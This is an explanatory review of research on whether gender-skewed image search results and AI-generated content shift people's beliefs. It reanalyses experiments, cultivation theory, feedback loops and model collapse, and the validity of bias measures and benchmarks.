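After their 2013 audit, Kay and colleagues used the Google pictures to build their own results pages. Each page had eight pictures, and each job had up to seven versions of the page, including all men, all women, equal numbers of each, and the gender mix in the labour statistics. US participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, saw one version for a job and picked the picture they would use to illustrate that job in a business presentation.

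People tended to pick someone of the gender that holds most of the jobs. Suppose women hold 80% of the jobs in an occupation. In Kay and colleagues' model, the odds that someone picks a given picture of a woman are then about 1.7 times the odds for a given picture of a man:

e^(0.928 × (0.8 − 0.2)) = 1.7

Here 0.928 is the coefficient for the share of workers who have the same gender as the person in the picture. The estimate is imprecise, and anything from about 1.1 to 2.8 would fit the data. The model also controls for how competent, professional or weird other raters found the person, so the poor quality of some pictures, such as those of female construction workers, probably doesn't explain the preference. A picture that scored one standard deviation higher on competence also had odds about 1.6 times as high.

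Participants also rated how well the whole page matched the job. In the model, adding women to a page raised its rating only if women held more than about 40% of the jobs. Male and female participants did not differ detectably in their ratings or choices.

This preference isn't necessarily prejudice. Someone who needs one picture to stand for all nurses has a good reason to choose a typical nurse, and may still think men are just as good at the job. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people about generated pictures. The participants also valued inclusive pictures but often thought the stereotypical ones were closer to what they had asked for.

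### How far pictures move an estimate

In another experiment, Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of US workers in a job were women. They also asked how much education the job required, whether it was growing and how prestigious it was, so that the question about women would stand out less. Two weeks later, the same people saw one of the altered results pages for that job, picked a picture for the presentation, and answered the four questions again on the next screen. Kay and colleagues don't say how many people took part, but their statistics suggest at least 200 pairs of estimates.

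Their model predicts the second estimate from the first one and from the page. With everything in percentages, it is

second estimate = 7.4 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × women's share of the pictures

For someone who first said 30%, the predictions are

- after a page with 10% women: 7.4 + 24.1 + 0.7 = 32.2%
- after a page with 50% women: 7.4 + 24.1 + 3.5 = 35.0%

Both predictions are above 30%, even though one page showed only 10% women, because low first estimates tended to rise the second time whatever the page showed. This often happens when people answer a difficult question twice. The predictions differ by 2.8 points, which is the effect of a 40-point difference in the share of women pictured.

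Kay and colleagues summarise the result as "shifting estimations on average ~7%", which is easy to misread as a change of seven percentage points. The 7% is the weight that people gave to the page. An estimate would differ by seven points only between a page with no women and a page with nothing but women. A five-point skew, which is typical of the audits, would move an estimate by

5 × 0.070 = 0.35 points

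Someone who would otherwise have said 50% would therefore say 49.65%. Even the 16-point gap for chief executives in 2013 would have moved an estimate by only about 1.1 points. The weight is uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.12), so a five-point skew could move an estimate by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

A weight of 7% also seems fairly sensible. Under Bayes' rule, eight pictures should get this weight if the earlier belief is worth about 106 observations. The participants knew a lot about these jobs, since their first estimates followed the labour statistics closely.

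People gave their first estimate two weeks before they saw the page of pictures, which made them less likely to remember that answer and repeat it. They gave the second estimate straight after seeing the page, so the two-week gap doesn't show that the effect lasts.

### Jobs that people know nothing about

Vlasceanu and Amodio chose four occupations that most Americans couldn't describe: chandler (a candle maker), draper (a cloth seller), peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). They showed 130 people in the US a mock page of Google image results for each one. For some jobs, 90% of the people pictured were men, and for the others, half were. These proportions matched the researchers' earlier results for "person" in different countries. The researchers decided at random which job got which kind of page.

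Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, before and after seeing the page. They then said who was more likely to be hired, and chose between a male and a female applicant based on their photographs. The table gives the share of answers that favoured a woman after each kind of page. The figures for the last two questions are calculated from the published test statistics.

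| Question | Page with 10% women | Page with 50% women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is more likely to do this job? | 31% | 58% | 27 points |
| Who is more likely to be hired? | about 27% | about 56% | 29 points |
| Which applicant would you choose? | about 39% | about 64% | 25 points |

These differences are much larger than the 2.8 points that the same two mixes would produce in Kay and colleagues' model. One reason is that people who have just learned what a peruker is have no prior knowledge to weigh against the page. Vlasceanu and Amodio chose unfamiliar jobs so that they could see how people form a first idea of a typical worker without the influence of existing beliefs.

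The form of the question also makes the differences larger. Participants had to answer "a man" or "a woman", so a person whose estimate of women's share rose from 48% to 51% would switch answers. If many people start out close to 50%, a small change in their beliefs can change a lot of answers. The 27 points are the share of people who answered differently, and individual estimates need not have moved by nearly that much.

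Before seeing any pictures, participants answered "a man" somewhat over 60% of the time. The pages with 90% men didn't change this significantly, whereas the balanced pages raised the share of "a woman" answers by about 19 points. Most of the gap between the two kinds of page in this experiment therefore arose because the balanced pages weakened an assumption that people already held. The pages with 90% men may have had little effect because they matched what people expected.

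A second experiment with 137 people compared pages with 90% men and pages with 70% women. This time, the mostly male pages raised the share of "a man" answers by about 11 percentage points. The mostly female pages raised the share of "a woman" answers by about 32 points. In a third experiment with 128 people, participants were about 33 points more likely to choose the female applicant after seeing a page of mostly women than after seeing a page of mostly men.

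The effect on real hiring is probably smaller than in this experiment, because employers have CVs, references and interviews, and usually know something about the job. The participants had only two photographs and no reason to care who got the post. Vlasceanu and Amodio calculate that about two thirds of the effect on hiring came through participants' idea of the typical worker. But participants had stated that idea shortly before they chose an applicant, so some may have chosen one to be consistent with their earlier answer.

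### Pictures compared with text

In a 2024 study, Guilbeault and colleagues had people run real searches instead of looking at mock pages. In March 2022, 423 people from a US sample matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity completed one of three versions of the task. One group searched Google Images for occupations and uploaded a picture of each. Another searched Google News and uploaded a written description of each. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Each participant rated 22 of 54 occupations.

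The researchers measured how far the ratings were from zero in either direction. On average, the image group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of either the text group or the control group. The text and control groups differed by only 0.001.

If we read the scale as a share of men, 0.06 is three percentage points, such as a change from 67% men to 70%. The effect was larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. What people uploaded differed much more than their ratings did. The pictures were 0.42 further from zero than the texts, mainly because a text can describe a job without indicating anyone's gender, which a photograph of a person usually can't do.

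This experiment is good evidence that searching for pictures of jobs makes people's associations slightly more gendered for at least a few minutes, because the researchers decided at random who searched for what. An earlier study with nearly the same design, but no control group, had the same result. The new experiment is weaker evidence that text has no effect. Guilbeault and colleagues' test for this rules out only differences of 0.11 or more, which is almost twice the effect they found for pictures.

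A stronger association also isn't always less accurate. Someone who rated nurse practitioner, one of the 54 occupations, as more female after searching for pictures may have moved closer to the labour statistics. The main result concerns how gendered the ratings were, so it doesn't show how often the pictures misled people.

After the searches, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. A positive score meant that a participant sorted faster when words for men shared a key with science and words for women shared a key with the arts. All three groups had positive scores on average. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, a statistically significant difference. The text group scored 0.06 higher than the control group and 0.05 lower than the image group, but neither difference was significant.

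So the test doesn't show that images affect implicit associations more than text does. When participants retook the test three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. This suggests that some effect of the images lasted, but it doesn't show a difference between images and text, because the comparison is again with the control group. Psychologists disagree about how reliable these tests are, and the scores were less stable across the researchers' own studies than the ratings were. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results "suggestive" and rely mainly on the ratings.

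### When people choose their own pictures

Guilbeault and colleagues used a similar task in their 2025 study of age, which 459 people completed in November 2023. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture of each, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things before making the same kind of estimate.

For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. The researchers randomised only who searched for occupations and who searched for apples. The participants chose their own pictures, so the difference may reflect what they already believed rather than an effect of seeing a woman. Someone who already thinks of dancers as young women will probably upload a picture of a young woman and also give a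 low average age, even if the picture has no effect.

The comparisons with the control group give smaller figures. People who uploaded a picture of a woman gave ages 1.75 years below the control group's, and people who uploaded a picture of a man gave ages 0.64 years above. These two gaps should add up to about 5.46 years, but they add up to 2.39, and the results section doesn't explain why. The comparisons also have the same problem as the larger figure, because people who chose to upload a woman may differ from the control group in ways unrelated to the picture.

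A purely randomised comparison would treat the image group as a whole. If half of its uploads showed women, its estimates would differ from the control group's by

(−1.75 + 0.64) ÷ 2 = −0.56 years

But this comparison wouldn't answer the researchers' question, because pictures could widen the age gap between women and men without changing the overall average. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign each participant to see a picture of a man or a woman.

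Another analysis partly addresses the problem by allowing for differences between people and between occupations. In the control group, participants gave ages 2.15 years lower for occupations that they thought women were more likely to do. In the image group, the age gap between occupations for which participants uploaded images of women and those for which they uploaded images of men was 0.84 years larger. An effect of somewhat under a year is therefore plausible, but this still isn't a clean estimate, because it compares the gender in one group's images with the gender that the other group thought was most common.

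The abstract also states that searching for pictures amplifies bias in hiring preferences, but the main evidence for this comes from the control group, who hadn't searched for pictures of any occupation. These participants recommended hiring older people for occupations they associated with men, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 occupations. The correlation therefore reflects what they already thought about age, gender and hiring.

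### Errors that feel harmful

Search results may affect how people feel about an occupation even if they don't change beliefs about who does it. In the second study of *An Image of Society*, Metaxa and colleagues showed people results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked for their impressions of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it. The answers depended on both proportions and on the participants' own gender and race. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe this study as finding that gender-biased results lowered people's sense of belonging but had very small effects on their beliefs about who does the job.

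Wang and colleagues then tested beliefs and feelings separately, using mistakes in photo search. If someone searches their phone's photos for "oven" and the software returns pictures of women with no oven in them, the mistake reinforces a stereotype about women and cooking. If the software wrongly returns pictures of men, the mistake goes against the stereotype. If it wrongly returns pictures of women for "bowl", the mistake is neutral, because people don't associate bowls with either gender.

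In the first experiment, 600 people, half of them women, each saw one of these kinds of page. Each page had eight pictures, five correct and three wrong. The comparison between "oven" and "bowl" was especially well controlled. Every correct picture contained both objects and every wrong picture contained neither, so the researchers could use the same eight pictures and change only the search word. They also ran a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

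After describing the page in a few sentences, participants wrote tags and captions for new pictures, which is work that online annotators really do and which companies use to train image software. They then saw the page again and answered questions about several things:

- whether women or men use the object more, and which of them tend to be homemakers
- how warm and how competent women are
- whether they felt respect, pity, disgust or envy towards women
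- whether they agreed with statements that are sexist in a protective way, such as the idea that men should look after women

After adjusting for the number of tests, Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in these answers. If the stereotyped mistakes had changed people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, at least some of the answers should have differed.

In the second experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different kinds of mistake, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). They rated the stereotyped mistakes 0.62 points higher than the neutral ones. The difference came almost entirely from women, who rated the stereotyped mistakes 1.06 points higher. Among men, the difference was 0.18 points and not significant.

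In a further experiment with more objects, 300 people reported whether the mistakes made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. Women again rated stereotyped mistakes as worse than neutral ones, by 0.67 points, and this time men did too, by 0.33. But men were more bothered by mistakes that went against a stereotype than by those that fitted one, especially when the object was something to wear. For example, they objected more when the software wrongly detected lipstick on a man than on a woman.

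Wang and colleagues suggest that some men felt their masculinity was under threat, or that the ratings partly reflect hostility towards transgender people. They conclude that developers shouldn't try to reduce every mistake that people call harmful. This seems right, but it also makes the women's ratings harder to use. If ratings of harm can reflect prejudice, they can't show on their own whether the software has wronged anyone. We also need to judge whether people have good reason to feel harmed.

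The null result for beliefs is informative because the experiment was large and used many measures. It doesn't contradict Kay and colleagues. Their pages looked like evidence about who does a job, whereas each picture on these pages was labelled to show whether the object was really there. Participants knew that the software had made a mistake, and a picture of a woman wrongly labelled "oven" is no evidence that women cook more. The stereotype may also have been rather weak. In an earlier survey by Wang and colleagues, only 12 of the 23 people asked about ovens said that Americans associate them with women. But 17 of 20 said so about hair dryers, so a weak stereotype can't explain the whole result.

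The ratings of harm have a different weakness. The researchers asked the same people directly how harmful each stereotyped and neutral mistake was, so the contrast was easy to notice. Wang and colleagues compare this to reading about such mistakes in the news. That is realistic, but someone looking for a holiday photo might not notice the pattern, or might not mind it. The average difference among women, about one point on a ten-point scale, could also mean that many felt nothing and some felt a lot.

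### Statements from autocomplete

Most of these experiments used pictures, but *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) used sentences based on Google's autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a query. The researchers recruited 122 Spanish speakers online, 89 of them men, and asked how far they agreed with statements about women and men, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

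Half of the statements came from autocomplete and expressed a stereotype, such as "Men suppress their feelings". The researchers wrote the other half to describe well-established facts, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. In one condition, the researchers told participants that AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones. In the other, they told participants nothing about the source. Fifty-eight people, most of the participants in the main comparison, completed both conditions five days apart.

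The label didn't significantly change how much people agreed with the stereotyped statements or how long they took to judge them. The median agreement rating for these statements was 3, the neutral midpoint, in both conditions. But people spent about 0.3 seconds longer on the factual statements when they knew that some of the material came from AI.

This suggests that a general warning about AI does little to make people more sceptical, but the test was weak. Participants couldn't tell which statements the warning applied to, and a median on a five-point scale can stay the same while some people change their answers. Agreement and reading times for the stereotyped statements were about the same with and without the label, so the data don't support Serrano and colleagues' suggestion that people may examine AI-generated content less carefully than human writing.

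The experiment also doesn't show whether autocomplete changes what people believe about women or men. Testing that would require measuring beliefs after showing the suggestions to some participants and not to others. In this experiment, every participant saw stereotyped statements, and only their knowledge of the source varied.

None of the experiments described here gave people an AI-written summary about a social group and then measured their beliefs about that group. Serrano and colleagues describe the effects of language models on their users as underexplored. The nearest comparison is the text group in Guilbeault and colleagues' 2024 study. That group's ratings were about the same as the control group's, but its participants mostly read descriptions that didn't mention gender. A summary that says "most engineers are men" makes a direct claim about the group, and readers might give it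 more or less weight than a page of pictures, depending on how much they trust the source.

### What one online session can show

Participants in an experiment may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk seems highest in Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiments. Participants answered the same question about gender just before and just after seeing a page of men and women, and many would have noticed what had changed. The researchers also asked about workers' age, salary, friendliness and intelligence, which may have partly disguised the purpose.

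Kay and colleagues reduced the risk further by waiting two weeks before showing the pictures. Their participants could still have guessed the purpose, but the effect was so small that demand effects could account for only a slight change in answers. The null result from Wang and colleagues also suggests that people don't automatically give stereotyped answers after seeing stereotyped pages. Their cover story, in which participants imagined searching their own photo album, may have helped to hide the study's purpose.

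Pictures can also have a real but very brief effect on people's answers. Someone who has just seen a picture of a 25-year-old may give a lower average age for the occupation because that number comes to mind first, and might answer differently the next morning. Most of the measurements were taken within minutes of people seeing the pictures, so they can't distinguish a changed belief from a temporary impression.

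All of the experiments whose recruitment is described here used paid online participants. Such people answer a lot of surveys, and some studies accepted only those with a good record. Wang and colleagues, for instance, required that employers had approved at least 98% of a participant's previous work. These participants probably look at a results page more carefully than someone searching in a hurry, which could make the effects larger than usual. They may also be better at guessing what a study is about.

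Both of Guilbeault and colleagues' samples matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, so an unusual mix of people is less likely to have produced the results. But the participants were adults, and much of the concern about pictures of occupations is about children who haven't yet chosen a career. Children's beliefs may be easier to change, as adults' beliefs about perukers were. Most of the experiments also varied only gender, so they can't show how search results affect beliefs about ethnic minorities, disabled people or migrants. *An Image of Society* varied race as well.

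The sessions were short too. Kay and colleagues' participants saw eight pictures of a job once, and even the 22 searches in the 2024 study were part of a session of about 35 minutes. Wang and colleagues think the effects on beliefs are probably too diffuse and slow for such an experiment to detect, and that observing people over a long period would be a better method. They may be right, but a short experiment that finds no change isn't evidence of a slow change, because the result would be the same if the pages had no lasting effect.

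## Whether the effects last and shape later results

Most experiments on search results measure beliefs within minutes, and one followed up with people after three days. But people use search engines for years. Over that time, a small effect could add up to a large one, or it could fade before each new search.

Suppose a reader thinks that 30% of the people in a profession are women. Each page of results shows one woman in ten pictures and moves the estimate 7% of the way towards 10%, which is roughly the weight that Kay and colleagues found. The first page lowers the estimate to 28.6%. If nothing fades, ten such pages lower it to

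10 + 20 × 0.93¹⁰ = 19.7%

If half of the accumulated change fades between pages, the estimate never falls below about 27.4%, no matter how many pages the reader sees. Most of the evidence on long exposure comes from research on television.

### Cultivation theory

In their 1976 article *Living with Television*, George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out what became known as cultivation theory. According to this theory, years of watching television lead people to see the real world as more like the world on the screen. Its central prediction, as described in Potter's *Cultivation Theory and Research* (1994), is that people who report watching more television are more likely to hold beliefs that match what it shows.

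Gerbner compared heavy viewers, who watched at least four hours of television a day, with light viewers, who watched less than two. A First Look, a website on communication theory, defines the cultivation differential as the difference between the percentages of heavy and light viewers who gave the "television answer" to a question. Much of the early work was about crime, which was at least ten times as common in prime time as in real life. Researchers also applied cultivation theory to social groups, since men outnumbered women three to one on prime-time television, according to Museum.tv's *Audience Research*.

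A link between viewing and belief doesn't show that viewing caused the belief. Frightened people may stay at home and watch more television. Something else may also affect both. Suppose 100 people live in a dangerous neighbourhood, where 60% are heavy viewers and 60% are afraid of crime, and 100 live in a safe one, where both figures are 20%. Within each neighbourhood, heavy and light viewers are equally afraid. The totals are then

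- heavy viewers: (36 + 4) afraid out of 80 = 50%
- light viewers: (24 + 16) afraid out of 120 = 33%

Heavy viewers here are 17 percentage points more likely to be afraid, even though television has no effect. Similarly, when Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald accounted for neighbourhood crime in Toronto in 1979, heavy viewing no longer predicted fear overall.

In 1980, Paul Hirsch published a critical reanalysis of the surveys that Gerbner's team had used. The team had mostly controlled for characteristics such as age and education one at a time. When Hirsch controlled for several at once, the link with viewing largely disappeared. He also found that people who watched no television were more fearful than light viewers, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

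Gerbner's team replied that television affects some groups more than others. It might draw people with different backgrounds towards the same view, or affect people most when what they see matches their own experience. Such effects could cancel out in an overall average. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any overall correlation would fit it.

Later studies have found a small positive correlation on average. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan's *Television, Continuity, and Change* (2021) combined 3,842 results from 406 separate samples and found an average correlation of 0.107. An earlier review, Morgan and Shanahan's *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*, found 0.09. If half of all people were heavy viewers and half gave the television answer, a correlation of 0.107 would mean that about 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers gave it.

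Combining hundreds of samples makes the average more precise, but it doesn't remove a bias the studies share. If most of them didn't allow for neighbourhood crime, the average doesn't allow for it either. The true effect could also be larger than the correlation suggests, because light viewers have seen a lot of television too, and they talk to heavy viewers. The same problem would affect a comparison of heavy and light users of search engines.

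Search also differs from television in that users choose what to look up. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.123, but it was lower in studies that measured active use. The figure for television may therefore overstate the effect of searching.

### Two decades of prime-time characters

In *Documenting Portrayals of Race/Ethnicity on Primetime Television over a 20-Year Span*, Tukachinsky, Mastro and Yarchi (2015) looked for long-term effects of how television portrays ethnic groups. They coded 2,575 regular characters in 345 of the most watched US shows, from 12 seasons between 1987 and 2009. They matched each pair of seasons with one of six national election surveys, in which 5,262 non-Hispanic White respondents rated their warmth towards Black and Latino people from 0 to 100.

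Latinos were 0.3% of the characters in 1987–89 and 3.3% in 2007–09, when they made up about 16% of the US population. Only three of the 2,575 entries were Native American, and two of those were the same character in different seasons. About 24% of Latino characters were highly sexualised, compared with 8% of Black characters.

White respondents felt warmer towards both groups when more of the group's characters had high social or professional status, and colder when more of them were highly sexualised. But they also felt colder towards Black people when more Black characters were likeable and morally good. Tukachinsky and colleagues suggest that viewers may not have seen these characters as typical of Black people. In earlier research on *The Cosby Show*, White viewers liked its Black family, but this liking did not extend to Black people in general.

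According to the abstract, these portrayals contribute to White people's attitudes, but the evidence is weak. Thousands of people responded, but there were only six surveys, so each measure of television had only six values. The model for each ethnic group used four of these measures. A model with four slopes and an intercept can fit six averages almost perfectly, whatever made them differ. The first pair of seasons contained one Latino character, and the second contained none.

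Other things also changed between the surveys. The 2008 survey, for example, took place around Barack Obama's election. The surveys didn't ask which shows people watched, so the researchers couldn't check whether viewers' attitudes differed from those of people who never saw these characters.

### Women leaders in Indian villages

*Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009), a study in the Indian state of West Bengal, gives much better evidence that long exposure can change beliefs, though the exposure was to real people. Since 1998, the law has reserved a third of village council chief posts for women at each election. Officials select the councils by counting down a numbered list, so which places get a female chief is effectively random. The study compared places with different histories of reservation.

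In 2008, women won 18.5% of the unreserved posts in places that had reserved the post for women at both previous elections, compared with 11% in places that had never reserved it. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But women's share of ordinary council seats open to both sexes also roughly doubled, from 4.9% to 10.7%. Reserving the post for a single five-year term had no clear effect on either share.

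Beaman and colleagues also surveyed about 13,000 villagers in 2006 and 2007. Each person heard a recorded speech by a council leader and a description of a leader's decision. The words and actions were the same for everyone, but the leader was male for half the villagers and female for the other half. In places that had never reserved the post for a woman, men rated the female leader slightly less effective than the male one, by 0.054 standard deviations. In places that had, there was no such gap. The estimate was similar but less precise where the reserved term had ended at least three years earlier.

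Exposure to female leaders changed men's beliefs about what women could do, but it did not weaken their stated preference for male leaders. In places without reservation, men rated male leaders about 1.4 points above female leaders on a ten-step scale, and the gap was, if anything, larger in places with reservation.

Much of this doesn't apply to pictures on a screen. Villagers could judge a chief by the wells and roads she provided over five years, and the change was concentrated among men who knew their chief's name. Someone who scrolls past a picture of a female chief executive learns at most that some chief executives are women. The quotas also gave women power, so women who stood in later elections may have benefited from party contacts or a former chief's encouragement, even where voters' beliefs stayed the same.

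Beaman and colleagues studied what happens when people see women in a role women rarely hold. Their results don't show that seeing men in that role for years would strengthen a stereotype, since people may already expect to see men there.

### How results could shape later results

If skewed results change what people do, they could also change the data that later systems use. Vlasceanu and Amodio propose a cycle in which social inequality shapes search results, which lead people to make decisions that maintain it. The table shows a longer version that includes clicks, new pages and retraining.

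| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search results under-represent a group or show it in stereotyped roles | Shown in the field | Audits, including the correlation with gender inequality across countries |
| People who see these results change their beliefs | Shown in the laboratory | Experiments, mostly lasting minutes |
| Their new beliefs lead them to click on and publish more material that fits the stereotype | Assumed | People often prefer stereotypical pictures, but no experiment described here shows that skewed results strengthen this preference |
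| These clicks and pages change the data that later systems use | Assumed | Engines index new pages, but companies don't publish how clicks affect rankings |
| Later systems produce more skewed results | Simulated | Researchers have retrained small models on their own output |

Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that repeated exposure may have a cumulative effect, but they didn't test this.

The cycle might continue even if nobody's beliefs change. A web designer who needs a picture of an engineer may copy one of the first results without thinking about who engineers are. If the picture shows a man, the new page adds another picture of a male engineer to those that later searches can return.

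Clicks can also preserve a ranking that doesn't reflect users' beliefs. Suppose an engine puts a picture of a man first and an equally good picture of a woman second, and people click the first position twice as often. After 300 clicks, the man's picture has 200 and the woman's has 100. If the engine scores quality by clicks, the man's picture will score twice as high and stay on top. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each picture's clicks by the usual click rate for its position, which gives the two pictures equal scores.

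### A share that shrinks by 5% a round

A small loss at each round of such a cycle can eventually remove most of a group. Suppose women are 25% of the engineers in a pool of pictures, and each new pool consists of material that people and systems made from the last one. If each round multiplies women's share by 0.95, then

share after n rounds = 25% × 0.95ⁿ

The share halves about every 13.5 rounds. Now suppose that a fixed part of each new pool comes from an independent source, such as photographs taken at randomly chosen engineering firms, in which 25% of the people are women. If this part is f, then

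new share = (1 − f) × 0.95 × old share + f × 25%

| Rounds | No independent data | 10% independent | 50% independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 23.8% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 19.3% | 20.8% | 23.8% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 18.9% | 23.8% |
| 20 | 9.0% | 17.6% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 17.2% | 23.8% |

With 10% independent data, the share of women stops falling at 17.2%, because the independent photographs then add as many women as each round removes. The share doesn't return to 25%, and it would settle lower if the independent photographs also under-represented women.

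Keeping old data also helps. Suppose nobody deletes anything, and each round adds a batch as large as the original pool, in which the share of women is 0.95 times the pool's current share. After 50 rounds, women still make up about 21% of the pool, even without any new independent data. The share would take more than a million rounds to halve.

The 0.95 is only an assumption, and the audits of occupations don't suggest such a fast decline. If each year were a round, a 5% loss per round would have reduced women's share of the images for an evenly split job from about 45% in 2013 to 30% by 2021. *An Image of Society* estimated 42%, which is within the margin of error of the 2013 figure. However, Google may have adjusted its results between those years, so a weak cycle could have existed without showing up in these figures.

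### Models trained on model output

Language models now write some of the text on the web, and later models may learn from it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied an effect they call model collapse. When each model learns from the output of the one before, rare content disappears first, and eventually the outputs become more and more alike.

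One cause is chance. Suppose one text in 1,000 expresses a certain opinion, and a model produces 1,000 texts to train the next one. Even if the model reproduces the proportions perfectly, the chance that none of the texts contains the opinion is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%

A later model that learns only from these texts has no way to recover the opinion.

Chance alone can move a group's share up or down, whereas the factor of 0.95 steadily lowers it. In the simplest version of Shumailov and colleagues' theory, one kind of content eventually replaces all the others, and each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. A group with 20% of the texts would therefore have a 20% chance of eventually making up all of them and an 80% chance of vanishing. But if each round used a million texts, this would take about a million rounds. A rare opinion is at much greater risk of disappearing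 by chance than a large minority is.

The theory also assumes that developers discard all the original data. When researchers did this in an experiment with a small language model and Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error rose from 20 to 28. Performance fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round.

Other researchers have questioned whether discarding the real data is realistic. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse doesn't occur if developers keep the real data and add each generation's output to it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wide range of statistical models. The models' error levels off at no more than π²/6 (about 1.64) times what it would be with the real data alone.

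*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But the disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. In one of its comparisons, synthetic text replaces real text while the total amount of data stays fixed, and the model does worse than it would with real text only. A model can be worse in this sense without continuing to get worse. Similarly, in the pool that kept its old pictures, women's share was below 25% but hardly falling.

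These studies are about rare content and prediction error in general, not about social groups. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested gender directly. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then retrained it five times on biographies it had written. After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each, such as nurse and physician. The researchers scored how much its success depended on the person's gender, with a higher score meaning a larger gap.

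In one version, the model continued real biographies from their openings, and the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model became better at recognising female nurses relative to male ones, and male professors relative to female ones, so retraining strengthened associations that were already in the data. Nearly half of the text in each round was human-written, because the openings were real. Including human text therefore doesn't necessarily stop the gap from growing, at least when the same text is reused each round and the model writes the rest of each biography.

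In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds but was back to 13.5 after five. By then the model was also less accurate at recognising professions overall, at 72% instead of 80%. In two other versions, each round started from an earlier model instead of the latest one, and the gap ended at 17.9 and 18.9. Proskurina and colleagues call the increase consistent, but in one of the four versions the gap ended almost where it began.

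Much larger models might behave differently, and developers can filter synthetic text before training on it. The test also measured how well the model recognised people's professions, not how it portrays them, so a model could become worse at recognising male nurses and still write about just as many of them.

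## Why representational harm is hard to measure

Nobody can observe representational harm directly, so most studies of it, like the retraining experiments, measure a proxy. For example, researchers count the women in a set of pictures and infer the harm from the count.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe how social scientists check such inferences and urge computer scientists to do the same. One check is for reliability, meaning that a measurement gives similar results when what it measures stays the same. A formula based on pupils' test scores gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the formula was probably unreliable.

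The other check is for construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table applies them to an audit that measures stereotyping by women's share of the pictures of engineers.

| Aspect | Question | The engineers audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | An all-male page gets the worst score, as we would expect |
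| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | The count ignores how the pictures portray women |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the concept? | People should rate the pages with few women as more stereotyped |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | The count partly reflects who works in engineering |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things? | Pages with fewer women should lower viewers' estimates more |
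| Hypothesis validity | Does it support interesting hypotheses about the concept? | Women's share might be lower in less equal countries |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure? | An engine could improve its score by promoting demeaning pictures of women |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a measure can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) works through several of the questions for a new measure of gender bias in rankings, but Jacobs and Wallach found that computer scientists mostly skip this work.

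### Defining the harm

Researchers often rely on their own intuition to decide what counts as a stereotype. For their photo-search study, Wang and colleagues asked 80 people about the 80 kinds of object in a widely used image dataset. More than half of those asked saw a stereotype about women or men for only 13 objects, such as handbags and ties. Earlier researchers had treated software's false detections of spoons in pictures of women and keyboards in pictures of men as stereotypes. But none of the 17 people asked about spoons associated them with women, and none of the 15 asked about keyboards associated them with men. These samples are small, and a stereotype that few people recognise can still hurt the people who do recognise it.

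Poor definitions have also weakened published benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks for stereotyping. The test in its title gives a language model a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelt. It then checks which of two continuations the model assigns a higher probability, one about an exchange student who stars in art shows and plays or one about an exchange student who stars in the football team. The benchmark classifies this test under race, although Norwegian is a nationality and the first sentence describes a food rather than a group of people.

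Four of the researchers checked about 100 tests from each benchmark. The share without any flaw was as follows:

| Benchmark | Tests without any flaw | Tests with no flaw or only basic ones, such as typos |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, pairs of sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, needing only grammar | 38% | 48% |
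| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

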